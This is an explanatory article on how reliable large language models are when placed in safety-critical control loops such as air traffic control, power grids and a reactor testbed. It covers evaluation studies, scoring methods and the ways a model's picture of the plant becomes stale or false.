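# Reliability of language models in safety-critical control loops

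## What a safety-critical control loop is and where a language model can sit in it

A control loop is a repeated cycle of measuring a system, deciding what to do about it, acting on it and measuring again. Engineers call the system being controlled the plant, even when it is an aircraft, a power grid or a living room. Thermostats and autopilots run control loops, and so do people, such as air traffic controllers and reactor operators. Researchers now propose to put large language models into these loops as well. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that learns from a very large body of text how to continue any text it receives. The literature on such uses for power grids alone has grown since 2023 into four separate lines of work, according to *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for engineers.

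### The links of the loop

A home heating system has every link of the loop. The measurement is a reading of 18.2 °C from a sensor on the wall. The temperature of the room can differ from that reading, because the sun may be shining on the sensor or the reading may be some minutes old, so the thermostat works from a state estimate. The state is the set of facts about the plant that determine what it will do next, and the state estimate is the controller's approximation of those facts. Detection is comparing the estimate with the 20 °C the household has asked for and finding a shortfall. Resolution is choosing a remedy that ends the shortfall without overheating the room, and carrying it out. The boiler fires, the radiators slowly warm, and the sensor takes a new reading.

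Another example is an air traffic controller watching two airliners that are 40 nautical miles apart and flying towards each other at the same altitude, each at 480 knots. A long-range radar sweeps the sky about once every twelve seconds, and each aircraft covers 1.6 nautical miles in that time, so the picture on the screen is always a little out of date. High-altitude traffic in the United States generally has to stay five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. These two aircraft are closing at 16 nautical miles a minute and will break that rule in a little over two minutes. A predicted breach of a safety limit is called a conflict, and recognising it is the detection step. To resolve it, the controller might tell one pilot to climb, if no third aircraft occupies the higher level. The pilot repeats the instruction and carries it out, and the next few sweeps show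 whether the aircraft is climbing.

### Why a small error matters more here

A loop is safety-critical when a wrong, late or missing action can injure people or do serious damage. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) apply the usual engineering definition of safety, "freedom from unacceptable risk", to systems built on language models. They conclude that, besides performing its task well, such a system must stay within its hard limits even when its information is incomplete or its goals conflict. On a power grid, those limits include how much heat a power line can bear and the range within which voltage must stay.

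In a control loop, acting on a wrong instruction changes the plant, and the next decision has to start from the changed plant. Suppose somebody gives a chatbot the two-airliner problem as a puzzle, and its answer sends one aircraft up into the path of a third. The reader can spot the mistake and ask again, and the puzzle will be the same. If a control room issues that answer as an instruction, the pilot may have begun to climb before anyone spots the mistake. The original conflict then persists until the aircraft has gained its 1,000 feet, there is a new conflict above it, and less time remains to resolve both. An instruction that would have been right a minute earlier may now be wrong.

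Al-Refai and colleagues make the same point in general terms, noting that errors can accumulate over repeated cycles and that some actions are irreversible. Rojas and colleagues give the example of a power grid, where a misreported voltage limit affects the decision about how much each generator should produce, and a missed violation can damage equipment or cause a blackout. Delay also adds risk. If a model takes ten seconds to answer, the two airliners come 2.7 nautical miles closer in that time.

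### How a language model enters the loop

A language model takes in text (many current models also accept images) and produces text, so other software has to connect it to the plant. A program collects measurements, such as the voltages reported by a grid's monitoring network, and writes them into the model's input along with instructions and a record of recent events. The model then generates its output one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The output may be a sentence for a human reader or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a program and its inputs. For example, a tool call might request a run of the power-flow solver with a particular line switched off. Software reads the request, runs the program, and either returns the result to the model as text or passes a command to the plant. In a careful design, the command must first pass an automatic check. Al-Refai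 and colleagues describe this process as a cycle of observing, reasoning, acting and updating a memory, which is a control loop in which the language model makes the decisions.

What the model computes at each step is a probability. It assigns a text the value

P(text) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × P(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

and training adjusts the model so that real texts score highly. No term in that product refers to the plant. The laws that fix how current divides between two lines may well influence the output, since textbooks are full of them, but nothing in the procedure enforces them. Nor does the model have a built-in way to tell a number that a solver computed from a number that it generated itself, as Rojas and colleagues point out, and both look equally fluent on the page. A well-written dispatch report, the document that sets out what each generator is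 to produce, can therefore describe a schedule that overloads a line and give no hint of it. Their proposed remedy is a division of labour in which the model interprets the request, plans and explains, while trusted solvers do all the arithmetic.

### Four roles

The harm such an error can do depends on what the model is authorized to do and how much time there is to catch it. These two factors distinguish four roles. The times below are rough orders of magnitude.

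| Role | Authority | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Prepares studies and plans away from the running plant | Hours to months |
| Adviser | Recommends an action; a person decides | Seconds to hours |
| Supervisor | Sets targets that ordinary controllers then follow | Minutes |
| Direct controller | Issues the commands to the plant itself | Milliseconds to seconds |

A spokesperson for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told Fortune (2026) that the agency was beginning to use language models, along with other machine learning, to scan incident reports and other data for risk areas at airports that serve both aeroplanes and helicopters. This is offline work that feeds planning. A wrong answer leads a safety analyst to look in the wrong place or overlook the right one. That can matter a good deal in the long run, but the answer does not change any aircraft's course while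 the analyst checks it.

GridMind, a research system that Rojas and colleagues review, fits the adviser's role. It connects a language model to solvers for two standard grid problems: finding the best generator settings within the network's limits, and working out what happens if a line or generator fails. Operators can ask questions in ordinary language and still make the decisions themselves. It is unclear how much protection this gives, because the system presents right and wrong numbers in the same confident format, and operators can tell them apart only by running the solver again.

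The same tutorial includes a worked example of the supervisor role. EVAgent draws up charging schedules for electric cars by calling an optimisation program. Such a schedule gives each charger a target, and the charger's own electronics regulate the current. On a benchmark of charging sessions from Caltech, EVAgent reproduced the optimiser's best schedule, whereas a language model without the optimiser left 7.5 to 9.5 times as much energy undelivered. A bad schedule usually just inconveniences a driver by leaving the car undercharged, so the example illustrates the supervisor's role better than the danger.

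Researchers are studying direct control of grids by language models. In some of the work that Rojas and colleagues survey, a language model replaces a model-predictive controller, and its output is the control action. A model-predictive controller repeatedly computes the best sequence of moves over the next stretch of time, carries out the first move, and then computes again from fresh measurements. A language model that needs seconds for each answer is too slow for the many plants where a controller has to act many times a second.

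### The FAA's 2026 airspace software

SMART, the most prominent AI system to enter air traffic management this year, predicts congestion and does not direct aircraft, though it is easy to mistake for a language model that does. The FAA launched SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) around Washington, D.C., on 21 September 2026, and on 10 November it announced an expansion to all 22 centres that handle en route traffic. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) describes the chain of authority. SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict where congestion will form. FAA specialists in Washington analyse the results and send scheduling recommendations to the national command centre in Virginia. From there the recommendations go to individual facilities, whose managers decide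 whether to adopt them.

SMART therefore deals with traffic flow, which covers when flights leave and which routes they take. Human controllers remain responsible for separation, which means keeping two particular aircraft apart. The FAA's short fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, states this explicitly and places the software in a "planning layer" beside the existing systems. AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September* quotes the controllers' union president, Nick Daniels, as saying in April, "Humans will separate airplanes." SMART's forecasting range also suits flow planning. Daleo, a staff writer at *Flying*, quotes an executive at Thales, one of the companies involved in the project's early stage, who put the range at six months to a few hours before a flight.

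The FAA also credits SMART with finding "potential conflicts", a term that can be confusing here. In *MODERN SKIES* (2026), the FAA's announcement of the contract, the agency's head refers to scheduling conflicts that lead to delays. An example is more flights than an airport can take in an hour, which is a different problem from two aircraft being two minutes away from losing separation.

Neither the fact sheet nor the contract announcement mentions a language model. The FAA attributes SMART's forecasts to "AI" and describes the larger system around it as using "predictive modeling". The contractor, Air Space Intelligence, sells airlines a related product called Flyways, which OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) describes as crunching data on traffic, wind and weather to suggest more efficient routes to dispatchers. These descriptions fit forecasting and optimisation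 software. The system could still include a language model somewhere, but the FAA named language models when it described its incident-report work and has not done so in these accounts of SMART. SMART is an adviser in the sense of the table, but its record does not show how reliable a language model would be in the same role.

That record is thin. Ryan reports FAA figures showing that SMART had helped reroute 180 flights, saving an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel each. That is fewer than four flights a day, and the figures measure efficiency, not how often a recommendation was bad or who caught it. On 9 October, more than two dozen members of Congress had asked the FAA to suspend the system until it answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight, including a planned 90-day evaluation period. The national expansion came 50 days after launch, and its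 announcement did not address the questions about testing and training.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Experimenters can test a model for any of these roles with an open-loop or a closed-loop test. In an open-loop test, they show the model situations from a prepared list and score its answers, often against an expert's. Its answers don't affect the situations that follow. In a closed-loop test, a simulator, or occasionally a real plant, carries out the model's instruction, and the model has to deal with the result.

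Open-loop tests are easy to run, and they make models easy to compare because every model gets the same questions. But the prepared questions usually come from situations that competent controllers get into. A model that makes a mistake in a real loop soon faces situations that a competent controller would have avoided, and the test doesn't measure how it handles them.

The two results can be far apart. Suppose a model errs in 1% of ordinary situations and a task has 20 steps. From the open-loop score, we would expect 0.2 bad steps per run. Now suppose, pessimistically, that the model never recovers from the plant condition a single error creates, so every later step is also bad. The chance that step *t* is bad is then 1 − 0.99<sup>*t*</sup>, which adds up to about two bad steps per run over 20 steps, ten times the open-loop prediction. While errors are rare, the open-loop figure grows in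 proportion to the length of the task, and the pessimistic figure grows roughly with the square of the length.

Feedback can also help. If a thermostat fires the boiler by mistake, the temperature rises and the thermostat switches the boiler off again. Similarly, a model that uses the next measurement to correct its errors may do better in a closed loop than its open-loop score suggests. Whether feedback helps or hurts depends on the plant and the model, and only a closed-loop test can show which.

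Closed-loop tests vary in how much of the loop they close. Many simulators stop the clock while the model generates its answer, which hides the effect of delay. Others compute the consequences of an action but don't simulate any further change in the plant. Rojas and colleagues tested the agent GridDebugAgent on 39 grid cases in which a component failure causes violations of operating limits. They scored it by the violations that remained after its repairs, regardless of how well it wrote its diagnosis. The agent cut the total number of violations by 52.3% and fully repaired 17 of the 39 cases.

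## Sounding like an operator and giving the right instruction

A language model can sound like an experienced operator and still choose the wrong instruction, so it matters that the GridDebugAgent test scored repairs rather than prose. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference between sounding like an operator and giving the right instruction by having nine models act as an air traffic controller.

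In one exchange from the flight they used, the pilot of a small Cessna asked the tower at Hayward, across the bay from San Francisco, to come in "for the option", which leaves the pilot free to land, touch down and take off again, or make a low pass. The routine reply is to clear the aircraft for the runway, but the controller advised against it because there were flocks of birds on both runways. Nothing in the pilot's request indicated that there were birds. A language model that has only the radio conversation will probably give the routine reply with perfect wording and send the aircraft towards them.

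### Why the wording is easier to learn

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain which errors a model should make after its initial training on text. They compare writing a valid statement with a simpler task, which is to look at a statement and say whether it is valid. They prove that, roughly,

rate of errors in writing ≥ 2 × rate of errors in telling valid from invalid

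as long as wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. How well a model can tell valid from invalid depends on whether there is a pattern to learn. Spelling has one, and models rarely misspell. Birthdays have none, so a model can only have met the particular date before. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

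A model can learn radio phraseology, the standard wording of aviation calls, much as it learns spelling, because the same patterns recur throughout its training text. Transcripts repeatedly give the callsign first, then a short instruction, then a limit. The air pressure at Oakland this afternoon can't be inferred from such patterns and isn't in the training text, so a model can get it only from its input.

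Kalai and colleagues do not think models must inevitably make up answers, since a model can always say it doesn't know. They blame the way developers test and tune models. Under right-or-wrong marking, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With *t* at 0.9, the penalty is nine points, so answering scores better on average than "I don't know" only if the model is more than 90% sure. Human ratings also discourage models from admitting uncertainty. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate answers for training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the models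 learn to produce them.

The standard phrases used in control rooms make it even harder to tell a right instruction from one that only sounds right, because they fit so many situations. "Roger" is a proper reply to dozens of calls, and "Runway 31, cleared for takeoff" is correctly worded even if another aircraft is on the runway.

### Nine models in the controller's seat

The Cessna's flight was a sightseeing tour from Palo Alto, past San Francisco's main airport, across to Oakland and Hayward, and back. Ghazanfari and colleagues transcribed the radio traffic by hand and divided it into 36 turns, each with a call from the pilot and the controller's real reply. They gave a model the pilot's calls one at a time and had it answer as the controller. The test was open-loop because the pilot's calls were fixed and the model's instructions could not affect the flight. In half of the runs, the model's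 own replies stayed in the conversation and could influence its later ones, while in the other half the researchers replaced each reply with the real controller's before giving the model the next call.

They also varied the instructions, using five increasingly specific prompts. P1 was a bare request to act as a controller, P2 gave local details, P3 gave a list of priorities, P4 set strict rules and listed the permitted frequencies, and P5 was a near-complete script for the flight. Half of the runs included the transcript of a different flight, from another airport in the region, as a worked example. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 540 conversations and 19,440 turns.

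A tenth model, GPT-5.5, rated 4,500 of the replies from 1 to 5 on seven criteria. For each combination of model, prompt, example and history, it rated only the 25 replies most similar to the real controller's, so the ratings show the models at close to their best. Averaged over the nine models, callsign handling and brevity each scored about 4.1, while operational correctness, meaning whether the reply was the right response to the call, scored about 2.1.

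| Model | Callsign | Brevity | Correctness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.24 | 4.78 | 2.86 | 3.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.35 | 4.75 | 2.68 | 2.95 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 4.15 | 4.61 | 2.57 | 2.82 |
| Six open-weight models (average) | 4.07 | 3.77 | 1.74 | 1.91 |

These are average marks, not error rates, so they can't be used to work out how often a model would have put the aircraft in danger. All nine models scored far higher on callsigns than on correctness, and the best of them, GPT-5.4, reached only 2.86 for correctness. Size helped little among the open-weight models (those published for anyone to run). Qwen2.5 scored 1.75 for correctness with 7 billion parameters and 2.00 with 32 billion. Ghazanfari and colleagues point out that the gap between callsign and correctness scores is bad for safety, since listeners use fluency to decide how closely to check.

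The worked example brought the replies closer to the real controller's text for eight of the nine models. The judge's overall rating rose by 0.04 points, with five models improving, which is indistinguishable from chance. The example is a transcript of another flight, so it can show a model how controllers talk but not what traffic is over Oakland during the current flight.

Longer prompts made the models' replies less similar to the real ones. The researchers measured similarity with ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 for how many words two texts share in the same order. When models had the worked example and their own history, the three lightest prompts scored about 0.24, P4 scored 0.22 and P5 scored 0.16. Under P5, models began answering "Roger" to calls that needed an instruction. At turn 24 of the run that Ghazanfari and colleagues print, the controller should have ended radar service and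 sent the pilot to Hayward tower, but the model said "Roger" for the third turn in a row.

Their explanation is that errors compound, because each bare acknowledgement in the conversation makes another more likely. The evidence for this is good. Putting the real controller's replies back into the history raised the P5 score to 0.22, and all nine models improved.

The wording of P5 may be a further cause. It prescribes a bare "Roger." for fifteen kinds of call, including the pilot's call at turn 24, a readback (the pilot's repetition of an instruction) of an altitude limit. A model that simply obeyed the script would have missed the handover to Hayward. For the call about the option, P5 offers a runway clearance as an acceptable reply, whether or not there are birds. The researchers wrote P5 to test whether a prompt can be too specific, and it seems that it can.

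Supplying the true history also led models to invent facts. Real controllers volunteer the wind and the altimeter setting, the local air pressure that a pilot dials in so that the altimeter reads correctly. Models shown a controller doing this began to do it too, with made-up values, and the judge's score for avoiding invention fell from 2.9 to 2.4. An error of a tenth of an inch of mercury in the altimeter setting shifts the indicated altitude by about 100 feet. A made-up pressure is an example of a hallucinated state, a fact about the plant that no measurement supports.

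### How far the result carries

The models had no radar picture and did not know where other aircraft were, what the weather was or what was on the runway. Ghazanfari and colleagues conclude that no prompt can supply most of this missing information. A human controller working from the same transcript would have made mistakes too, so the score of 2.1 would be an unfair measure of a model connected to radar. But a controller who loses radar asks the pilots where they are, whereas these models sometimes invented weather, traffic and frequencies, even though four of the five prompts told them not to invent weather.

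Giving a language model the current state doesn't ensure that it will give the right instruction. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026), language models flew small drones in a closed-loop simulator, and a program wrote each drone's current state into the prompt at every step. Further training on the task made the flights substantially safer and let more of them finish, so the models' decisions had left much room for improvement even with the state in the prompt.

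All 19,440 turns come from one flight in one region. Repetition reduces the effect of chance, but it can't show how the models would perform in a busier sector or under another country's procedures. The fixed transcript is also a limitation, because a real pilot would have questioned a strange instruction. Ghazanfari and colleagues think that leaving out such questions makes early errors look less serious than they are. It might also make them look more serious, because a puzzled pilot gives the controller a chance to correct the mistake.

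The judge was harsher than the human expert who checked it. On a sample of 180 replies, the judge's average score for correctness was 2.89 and the expert's was 3.79. The expert still scored correctness lowest of the seven criteria, more than a point below callsign handling at 4.86. Neither correctness average represents typical replies, because half of the sample consisted of replies the judge had rated highly.

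The expert may also have been too lenient. At turn 23, one model announced traffic inbound to "runway 31 left" that nobody had reported. The judge gave the reply 1 overall, but the expert gave it 5 on every criterion, including not inventing information. Only one expert took part, and the judge's marks were visible on the rating sheet.

The study gives some reason to expect better results from the stronger models that now exist. The three proprietary models it tested averaged 2.71 for correctness, against 1.74 for the open-weight ones, while the two groups' callsign scores were almost the same. A stronger model may have learned more procedure and may request missing facts more readily, but it will still have no information about the birds at Hayward unless a person or an instrument reports them.

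### Scores that hide the gap

Near the end of the flight, the pilot told Palo Alto tower that the next landing would be a full stop. While the aircraft was still in the air, the model Gemma-2-9B told it to taxi to the run-up area, where pilots test their engines before departure. The judge and the expert both scored this reply 1 for correctness and 1 for safety. Its ROUGE-L score was 0.39, higher than the 0.31 that the best model averaged under the best conditions in the study. The reply shares six words with the real controller's, in the same order: "Cessna 715 Mike Tango", "to" and "the".

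Ghazanfari and colleagues found that ROUGE-L, a measure of text similarity, put the nine models in nearly the same order as the judge did, with a rank correlation of 0.93. For individual transmissions, the correlation was only about 0.5. It was 0.09 for the similarity of sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a sentence's content), which is meant to compare meanings, because controllers' transmissions are all about much the same things. Similarity scores may be good enough for choosing a model to develop further, but not for judging the individual transmissions that an aircraft acts on.

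Average accuracy can mislead even when models are scored on content. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (Chang, Guleria and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 1,000 radio calls from the ground-control frequencies of Singapore's Changi Airport. The models had to extract the type of action and its details, such as the callsign, taxiway, runway and any condition on the movement. This tested understanding, which was easier than issuing instructions in one important way, because the right answer was in the text.

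Ordinary scoring treats a missed greeting and a missed runway alike. For the new score, five tower controllers from Beijing rated how much each kind of detail matters to safety. Callsigns came out at 1.00, runways and movement conditions at 0.95 and greetings at 0.05. The score for a call is

score = *r* × (weight of the critical details the model got right) / (weight of all the critical details)

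where *r* is 1 if the model identified the type of action. If it did not, *r* falls to 0.8 for a low-risk action, 0.4 for a medium-risk one and 0 for a high-risk one, such as an order to taxi or hold.

A preview version of Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 0.69. Its F1 score for the details, an ordinary measure that counts omissions and false additions equally regardless of importance, was 0.82. Chang and colleagues also applied a strict rule that gives a call zero unless the action and every critical detail are right. Under that rule, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.25 and GPT-5.1 scored highest, at 0.42.

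The errors clustered in the details that determine where an aircraft may go. Leading models often got more than 94% of callsigns and frequencies right. Accuracy on movement conditions varied widely between models, and some got fewer than a fifth of the runways right, although the sample contained only 68 runway mentions. A model can address the right aircraft and recognise that the call is a taxi instruction, but leave out the instruction to stop before the runway.

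Real calls arrive as sound, and transcribing them lowered most of the scores. When Chang and colleagues put a speech recogniser in front of GPT-4o-mini, the weighted score fell from 0.45 on clean transcripts to between 0.01 and 0.07. Under the strict rule it was 0.00 with every recogniser they tried. The score for recognising the type of action hardly changed, from 0.42 on clean text to between 0.37 and 0.43 with the four versions of the Whisper recogniser, so anyone tracking only that score would have missed the damage. GPT-4o-mini is a small and rather old model, and recognisers trained on aviation radio should do better than the general-purpose ones in the test.

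Weighting only partly solves the problem, because a weighted average still lets correct answers on easy details offset a dangerous error. Suppose a controller orders one aircraft to give way to another. The callsign has a weight of 1.00 and the other vehicle 0.65, so a model that gets the callsign right and the vehicle wrong scores 1.00/1.65, or 0.61, for an order that could lead to a collision.

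*Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up with ratings from 40 controllers, therefore used a weighted geometric average, in which one serious miss pulls down the whole score. If the missed details make up a share *s* of the total weight, the score is about 0.00001 to the power *s*. In one example, a model turns a descent to flight level 240 (about 24,000 feet) into a descent to 250. The altitude makes up 0.32 of the weight, so the linear average is 0.68, while the geometric average is 0.02.

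The gap between the two kinds of score depends on the chosen constant, 0.00001. With 0.01 instead, the same mistake would score 0.23, so the gap alone is weak evidence for the geometric version. Its closer agreement with controllers is a better argument. Across 200 model outputs, controllers' ratings of acceptability correlated with the geometric score at 0.68, with the linear average at 0.59, and with ordinary F1 at 0.44.

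GPT-5.4 scored 0.74 on F1 and 0.54 on the geometric measure. The strict count is easier to interpret because it doesn't depend on the constant. GPT-5.4 got every action and every required detail right in 44% of 500 calls, and the best system in the study, DeepSeek-V4-Flash with a fuller prompt, reached 61%. Some of the remaining failures are harmless, such as a heading that a model recorded as part of the neighbouring phrase, but others are not. For example, an order to climb after passing a certain point shares most of its words with a plain order to climb, and models often dropped the condition.

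Better prompts helped a great deal here, unlike on the San Francisco flight. A few annotated examples doubled the average geometric score of four models, from 0.32 to 0.64. Further training with extra weight on critical details raised the score of one small model, Qwen3-8B, from 0.11 to 0.69. The contrast makes sense if the main obstacle on that flight was missing information, because examples can teach a model to find an altitude in the text but not to know which altitude is free of traffic.

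Even a good extraction score leaves other weaknesses unmeasured. Chang and colleagues also showed models 1,000 readbacks, 700 of them faulty, and asked how dangerous each error was. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-plus had nearly identical geometric scores on extraction, both about 0.34, but GPT-4o-mini rated the danger too low in 459 of the faulty readbacks, compared with 49 for Qwen-plus.

### Advice on a reactor testbed

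*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (Lim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a much more favourable account from nuclear engineering, concluding that properly configured language models can serve as effective "digital advisors" in nuclear facilities. The testbed, at Texas A&M University, imitates a small reactor without any nuclear fuel. Electric heaters warm a fluid that circulates through three connected loops, and a motor moves a dummy control rod. Unlike the models on the San Francisco flight, GPT-4o was given the system's current state through sensor readings, along with forecasts from a digital twin, a simulation that runs alongside the plant.

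The evidence for GPT-4o's advice is mainly one printed case. The testbed was idle with the rod fully inserted, and the user asked what would happen if electricity demand rose to 1.89 kW. GPT-4o's answer includes accurate readings and the limits of 80 °C for the loops and 200 °C for the heaters, and it recommends moving the rod gradually to about 66%. The answer is well organised and sensibly cautious.

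GPT-4o also wrongly compared readings from the idle plant with the twin's figures for the plant after the power increase, as if the two should already match. It reported that the low temperatures indicated "insufficient heat generation" and suggested that heat was not passing properly between the loops. The plant had no fault and was cold because it was switched off, but an operator who took the diagnosis seriously might have gone looking for a fault.

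Lim and colleagues praise the answer for giving a detailed procedure, with steps of 5% and holds of 30 seconds, but the answer they print contains no such steps. They also report that GPT-4o flagged impossible readings, such as negative flow rates, when they fed it corrupted data. They don't give the number of trials or misses, so its error rate can't be compared with the scores from air traffic control.

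In the study, GPT-4o only gave advice. It had no tools and sent no commands to the testbed. The control signals came from a separate, much smaller neural network trained on the testbed's own data, and in the published results they differed from recorded signals by 2.8% on average. That comparison was open-loop and tested a different kind of model from GPT-4o. The study describes no run in which anyone moved the rod on GPT-4o's advice and then measured whether the plant settled at the requested power.

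## How the model's picture of the plant becomes false

On the reactor testbed, GPT-4o reported a nonexistent fault even though its readings were accurate. Keeping an accurate picture of a plant takes more than accurate readings, and control engineers had a standard procedure for it long before language models existed.

### Predict, then correct

A conventional controller keeps its state estimate by repeating two steps. It predicts the plant's next state from the last estimate and the action just taken, and then it corrects the prediction with the next measurement. The general version of this procedure is the Bayes filter. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, write it as two equations. If b(s) is the probability that the plant is in state s, then

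predicted(s′) = sum over all s of P(s′, given s and the action) × b(s)

new b(s′) = P(reading, given s′) × predicted(s′) ÷ sum over all x of P(reading, given x) × predicted(x)

Suppose a valve is open and the controller commands it to shut. The command works 99% of the time, so the prediction step puts the chance that the valve is still open at 1%. Then a flow sensor that is right 95% of the time reports flow. The sensor would do so with a probability of 0.95 if the valve were open and 0.05 if it were shut, so the corrected chance that the valve is open is

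0.95 × 0.01 ÷ (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.16

The valve is probably still shut, but a 16% chance that it isn't is high enough to justify checking it. If a second, independent sensor also reports flow, repeating the calculation from 16% raises that chance to 78%.

Each of these readings multiplies the odds that the valve is open by 0.95/0.05, or 19. A reading that would look the same whether the valve were open or shut has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the estimate. A controller that reports "shut" because it sent the command hasn't used any reading to correct its prediction, so its estimated probability of an open valve stays at 1% even when water is running through the pipe.

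On 28 March 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania mistook a signal to close a valve for evidence that it had closed. The relief valve had opened as designed when pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, but it stuck open when the pressure fell. A lamp in the control room showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the operators relied on the lamp and did not heed other indications while coolant escaped through the valve for more than two hours. Believing that the system was too full of water, they also cut the emergency cooling from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Without that cut, the stuck valve would not have damaged the core.

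According to the President's Commission, the plant added the lamp after the relief valve stuck open a year before the accident. But the lamp looked the same whether or not the valve had responded to the signal, so its likelihood ratio was 1. The operators had better evidence, but it was hard to use because more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident and the printer that recorded them ran more than an hour behind.

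Software can have the same fault as the lamp. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a test of language models that use tools, lists faults that appear in bug reports. One is the "silent no-op", in which a tool returns "success" without changing anything.

A language model has neither step of the filter built in. In the usual design, as Chattopadhayay and Halder describe it, the model receives a growing log of actions and readings and has to work out the plant's state from that text at every control step. Two logs that justify the same estimate can lead the model to different actions because they are worded differently.

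### Old readings that stay in the log

A reading describes the plant at the moment of measurement, but it stays in the model's input after the plant has changed. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, measured the effect with 40 questions that a model had to answer by reading files. As soon as the model had read a false version of a key fact, the researchers restored the true one, so the model could answer correctly by rereading the file.

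The study compared four ways of handling text whose source file had changed. The first left the old text in place. The second alerted the model that the file had changed. The third was stricter and refused any answer until the model had looked at the change. The fourth used a program called Concord, which linked each piece of text to its source and, when the source changed, either replaced the text or removed it and required a new reading.

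| Correct answers out of 40 | Old text left | Alert | Forced to view change | Concord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 26 | 36 | 40 |
| GLM 5.2 | 15 | 23 | 31 | 40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 | 31 | 38 | 40 |

The alert helped surprisingly little, as models warned that the source had changed still got between 9 and 17 questions wrong. The perfect scores deserve somewhat less weight, because Concord received immediate notice of every change from the tool that made it. In a plant, a pipe can corrode without any such notice, so the program would have to keep taking measurements.

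A model can report an old value even when the log also contains the new one. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly reassigned a variable and asked the small model Qwen2.5-7B for its current value. Of 333 wrong answers, 331 were earlier values of the same variable. The current value was usually still recoverable from the model's internal activations. When Qwen had answered with an old value, a simple classifier reading those activations gave the current one an average probability of 84.8%.

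Their explanation concerns attention, which is how a model weighs earlier text when producing the next token. In a simplified one-layer model, the chance of copying a value equals its share of the attention. If the current value and *k* old ones attract equal attention, the current one has a 1/(*k* + 1) chance of being copied. After 19 changes to a valve's position, the model would report the current position correctly one time in 20. Large models do far better, and simple overwriting is no longer much of a problem for the strongest ones. With 256 old values in the text, GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 test questions correctly, although GPT-4o returned an old value on 32.

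### Losing track over many steps

Tracking a state through a long chain of changes is harder. Guo and colleagues wrote logs of 2,048 operations that moved parcels among 16 warehouse slots, or software files among 16 release slots. Some entries were cancelled or irrelevant. The model was given the starting positions, the rules and the whole log, and had to name the item now in one slot. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18. In nine of its 22 failures, Opus reached the output limit before finishing its answer. Both models were right in all 40 cases when they were given a list of the current contents instead of the log.

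In one of Opus's mistakes, a single missed move was enough to make the answer wrong. The model traced an item backwards through the log and got 210 moves in a row right. At the next move it should have gone from slot 8 to slot 14, but it stayed at slot 8 and ended up naming the wrong item.

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of models and found that they gather the relevant pieces of the history all at once, when the question is clear, rather than updating a picture of the world as they read. This suits a task with a few changes better than one in which each change depends on the last. Writing out intermediate steps lets a model do more sequential work, but it can make a mistake at any step.

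*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026), by contrast, reports that large enough models track people and things in natural stories more accurately than human readers do. But people and things change state less often in a story than in a warehouse log, and a story gives many more clues about them. A person, too, would need pencil and paper to follow the log, but a short program can replay it without error. For a control loop, the relevant comparison is between the model and such a program.

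### The model's own notes

A model's earlier conclusions also stay in the log, where they look much like data. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, studied this with two small models that had to archive unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. A background program occasionally locked or unlocked a file and announced which file it had changed, but not whether the file was now locked. The history always contained enough to work that out.

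When Qwen3-8B issued commands without reasoning first, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file were on locked files, compared with about 2% when it reasoned before each command. Keeping its earlier reasoning in the log made little further difference over eight turns but helped in longer runs.

The researchers then picked 75 moments at which the model had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and had the background program lock it. Without fresh reasoning, the model still moved the file in 31 cases when its notes were in the log, but in only 10 when they were not. The notes had helped the model while they were correct, but misled it once they were outdated. Fresh reasoning reduced the 31 cases to 21, which is still a poor result because the model had just seen an announcement of the change.

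Wrong notes also lead to more errors, as the run of "Roger" replies on the San Francisco flight suggested. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that asking models to check their own work did not fully fix the problem, while deleting all but the most recent turns helped considerably. According to the summary of this line of work in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), larger models are no less prone to the effect, but step-by-step reasoning removes it. Deleting old turns is safe only if nothing in them still matters, and they may hold the only record that an operator locked a valve shut six hours ago.

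### Missing values and guesses

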